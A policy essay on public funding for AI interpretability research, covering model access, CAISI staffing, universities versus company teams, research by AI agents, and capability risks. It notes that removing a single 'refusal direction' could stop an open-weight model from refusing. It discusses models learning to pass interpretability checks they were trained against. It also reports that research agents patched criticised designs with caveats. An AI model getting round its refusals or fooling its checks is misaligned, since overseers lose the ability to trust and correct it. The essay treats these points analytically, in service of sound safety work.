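In March 2025, four researchers told the White House, which was preparing its AI Action Plan, that the main obstacle was access to models' internal computations. *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* (Bau, McGrath and colleagues, 2025) observed that research on the internals of reasoning models was concentrating on China's DeepSeek R1. OpenAI had released its reasoning models earlier, and the researchers considered them better, but outsiders couldn't examine their internals. The researchers asked for a NIST working group to develop standards for secure access, sustained funding for projects such as the National Deep Inference Fabric, and dedicated computing for interpretability from three federal agencies.

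The recommendations would help their authors. Bau directs the Fabric, while McGrath and Schwettmann co-founded Goodfire and Transluce respectively, which study the internals of AI models. OpenAI has since admitted both organisations as assessors. This shows that a company can provide such access in a way it considers safe enough, but it does not help university groups that have not been invited.

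The Institute for Progress puts more emphasis on expertise and information inside government. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) recommend giving CAISI at least $84 million a year. An earlier proposal from the institute combined that budget with 184 staff, or about $457,000 per employee for salaries and all other expenses. Fist and colleagues consider CAISI's autonomy more important than its size, and want it to place staff inside the companies. They also want companies to publish more about how AI systems develop, such as how more reinforcement learning affects a model's abilities.

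None of the 23 headline recommendations in the institute's 2026 report is for an interpretability programme. In 2023, the institute's co-founder Watney called for one on the scale of the Human Genome Project. The report is about a different problem, the automation of AI research, so the omission doesn't show that the institute has changed its mind. Watney also thought that academics would have limited influence until they had public computing resources, but Amodei says that researchers can study many parts of interpretability without huge computing resources, and that the field needs more people.

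Those who see the main shortage as researchers, computing, or access to models could all be right about different kinds of research, because a project can't run without every input it needs. Suppose a country has enough researchers for 40 projects, enough computing for 60, and permission to examine closed models for five. If every project requires a closed model, the country can run only five, and doubling the computing won't add a sixth. If the projects can use open models, they don't need permission, and the number of researchers limits the country to 40.

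Earlier cases point to different shortages. The 41 teams that the Alignment Project shortlisted but didn't fund lacked money. AISI's blue team had the models' weights but no method it could trust. The three investigators at OpenAI eventually received more records than they could read. With more access, research would therefore soon be limited by a shortage of skilled people, who would need salaries.

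A funder could find out what its grantees lack by letting them choose what they receive. Schmidt Sciences already lets applicants ask for computing in place of some of the money. If a government offered each winner either $100,000 in cash or $200,000 worth of computing, and most took the cash, it would learn that computing was not the main constraint. White-box access to a closed model may not be the scarcest input for most projects, but it is the hardest to buy with a grant, because the government could offer it only if a company agreed or the law required it.

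### Company teams or universities?

Company teams have the models, the training records and usually more computing power than outside researchers. For example, Gurnee and colleagues compared a model's internals before and after its later training. Outsiders can't do this with a closed model unless the company supplies both versions.

University researchers can spend years on a question with no foreseeable use more easily than companies can. Amodei calls interpretability a natural fit for them because it resembles basic science. DeepMind's team has changed direction and now wants results within about ten years, and it particularly values work that will be useful within two to five. If other companies follow, somebody else will have to pay for attempts at a fuller explanation of how networks compute. A public grant for such work would probably go mostly to research that would not otherwise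 be done.

Ambitious projects might also be a bad investment, because DeepMind's team abandoned such work partly for lack of progress. The team thinks most additional researchers, in universities as well as companies, would achieve more with the practical approach. But if everyone takes this advice and it turns out to be wrong, nobody will be working on the ambitious approach. A few long grants for ambitious projects would be reasonable insurance, provided the researchers had to make predictions that others could test.

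Universities and non-profits are also more independent than companies. Companies can check one another, as Nanda's replication shows, but he had to use an open-weight model, so he could test whether the method worked on another model but not Anthropic's specific claims about Claude.

### What changes if AI does the research?

Those debating who should do interpretability research assume that people will do it. Fist and colleagues report that OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If AI systems could do interpretability research well, a small university group might be able to run as many experiments as a large company team.

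Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not made public. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each paper, along with six days, $3,000 in model credits, processors for experiments and web access. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the resulting work as they would a conference submission.

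The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed ideas similar to the authors' own but dismissed them after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When automated reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats instead of changing it. They finished with hours left and more than half of their credits unspent, so a shortage of time or money doesn't explain the result. A second run of one project, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways.

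Bias is unlikely to explain the rejections. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but the agents' automated reviews never recommended acceptance either, over dozens of rounds. Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents would fail.

Agents do better when they have a score to improve. In the Anthropic experiment on training a strong model with a weak one, copies of Claude far outperformed two human researchers. Fist and colleagues call that project open-ended, but Kirgis and colleagues classify it as a task with an automatic score. The Kirgis classification is more useful to a funder because it explains why agents could succeed there and fail on the NeurIPS questions. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in August 2026 that AI agents had mitigated ten alignment failures, an encouraging result for work that starts from a known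 fault.

If agents can do the engineering but lack judgement, they will speed up research only by a limited amount. Suppose a project takes ten months, six for engineering and four for choosing the question and interpreting the evidence. Even if agents made the engineering instantaneous, each project would still take four months, so the team would finish projects only 2.5 times as fast. Researchers who can choose good questions would become more valuable, and grants would need to cover more model use and less programming.

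Checking the work could become the largest cost. The Alignment Project's average grant, about $600,000, would fund 200 allowances of $3,000, not counting the processors. If an expert needed two days to judge each resulting paper, the reviews would take 400 working days. Ordinary peer review would be a poor substitute. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of them. A company could also submit many machine-written papers and publicise only the accepted ones.

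A funder might decide to wait, since the same research could cost much less in a few years. Waiting makes sense for repetitive work, such as labelling millions of features. Nanda suggests that very capable AI systems might one day inspect every feature in detail. Waiting makes less sense for training researchers, who take years to develop good judgement, or for developing methods of checking what AI systems report about themselves. The investigators at OpenAI relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records of an attack in which some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Somebody needs to develop an independent check before it becomes normal to rely on a model to examine its own conduct. Automation that lowers the cost of this research would probably also bring more capable models sooner.

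### Does understanding also speed up capabilities?

An engineer who knows why a model fails may be able to build a better one. Public funding for research into how AI works could therefore speed up the development of the powerful systems that worry many of the funding's supporters. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, lists capability gains among the risks of this research.

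Some advocates see faster AI progress as a reason to fund interpretability research. Bau and colleagues compare interpretability to biochemistry, which made drug companies far more effective than guessing at new medicines would have. They predict that the companies that understand AI will dominate the industry. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability commercially, and invited competitors to invest in it if they didn't want to fall behind. A government that mainly wants its companies to lead would welcome faster progress, while a foundation worried about losing control of AI would see it as a drawback.

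Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that if a short explanation could capture everything a model does, engineers could probably build a far smaller and more efficient model. Complete success in mechanistic interpretability might then be a breakthrough in capabilities, which is a further reason for concern. The concern is not yet pressing if they are right that the field has achieved almost nothing.

The examples so far are mixed. Gurnee and colleagues used their findings to design a new training method. They trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect, and it then behaved better in uninterrupted conversations. They describe the technique as general-purpose, so a developer could presumably try to use it to make a model more capable instead.

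Research on refusals carries a more immediate danger. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* cites the claim that a single direction in a model's internal values controls whether it refuses a request. If so, anyone who can alter an open-weight model could stop it from refusing by removing that direction. This would make the model's existing abilities easier to misuse, though it wouldn't make the model more intelligent.

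Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, made a safety test more informative without improving the model's abilities. Amodei and Watney also observed that AI capabilities had advanced much faster than interpretability, so those advances can't have depended on it very heavily.

Nobody appears to have measured the overall effect. In Amodei's picture of a race between interpretability and AI capabilities, a study's value depends on how much it speeds up each side. Suppose reliable interpretability is five years away and dangerously powerful AI is four. A study that brings interpretability forward by six months and powerful AI by one month narrows the gap from 12 months to seven. A study that brings both forward by six months leaves the gap unchanged, and one that mainly improves capabilities widens it.

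Funders can influence this balance through the projects they choose. Companies would often fund research that makes models more capable even without public support. They spend less on studies of hidden faults, unreliable audits and failed methods, which probably also do less to advance capabilities. A funder worried about advancing capabilities would therefore choose many of the same projects as one worried about wasting money.

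Whether to publish findings is harder to settle. A company that keeps a discovery about its own model secret can still use it to build a stronger system, while outside safety researchers learn nothing. Secrecy prevents capability gains more effectively when a university makes the discovery, but it also keeps the finding from the developers of closed models, the only people who could apply it to them.

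Fist and colleagues want companies to return to the openness of 2020, when OpenAI published details of GPT-3's design, training and data. They argue that most frontier companies in the United States and China probably know the general science already, so publishing it would do little to change who leads. They would exempt some new breakthroughs that foreign companies lack, and they oppose legally requiring companies to disclose this scientific information.

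Openness can also make a test less reliable. Amodei argues that developers should treat interpretability as an independent check and be very reluctant to train production models on its results, because a model could learn merely to pass the check. Once researchers publish a detection method, any developer can train against it, even by accident. The reflection training raises a similar problem. It puts words such as "honest" and "integrity" into the model's internal workspace, where the Jacobian lens detects them. These representations affect behaviour, since removing them largely reversed the improvement. But finding "honest" in that model is weaker evidence of honesty than finding it in a model without that training.

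A public funder could require grantees to publish their methods and results, but keep some of the test prompts and models with planted faults secret, so future audits can use material no developer has trained against.
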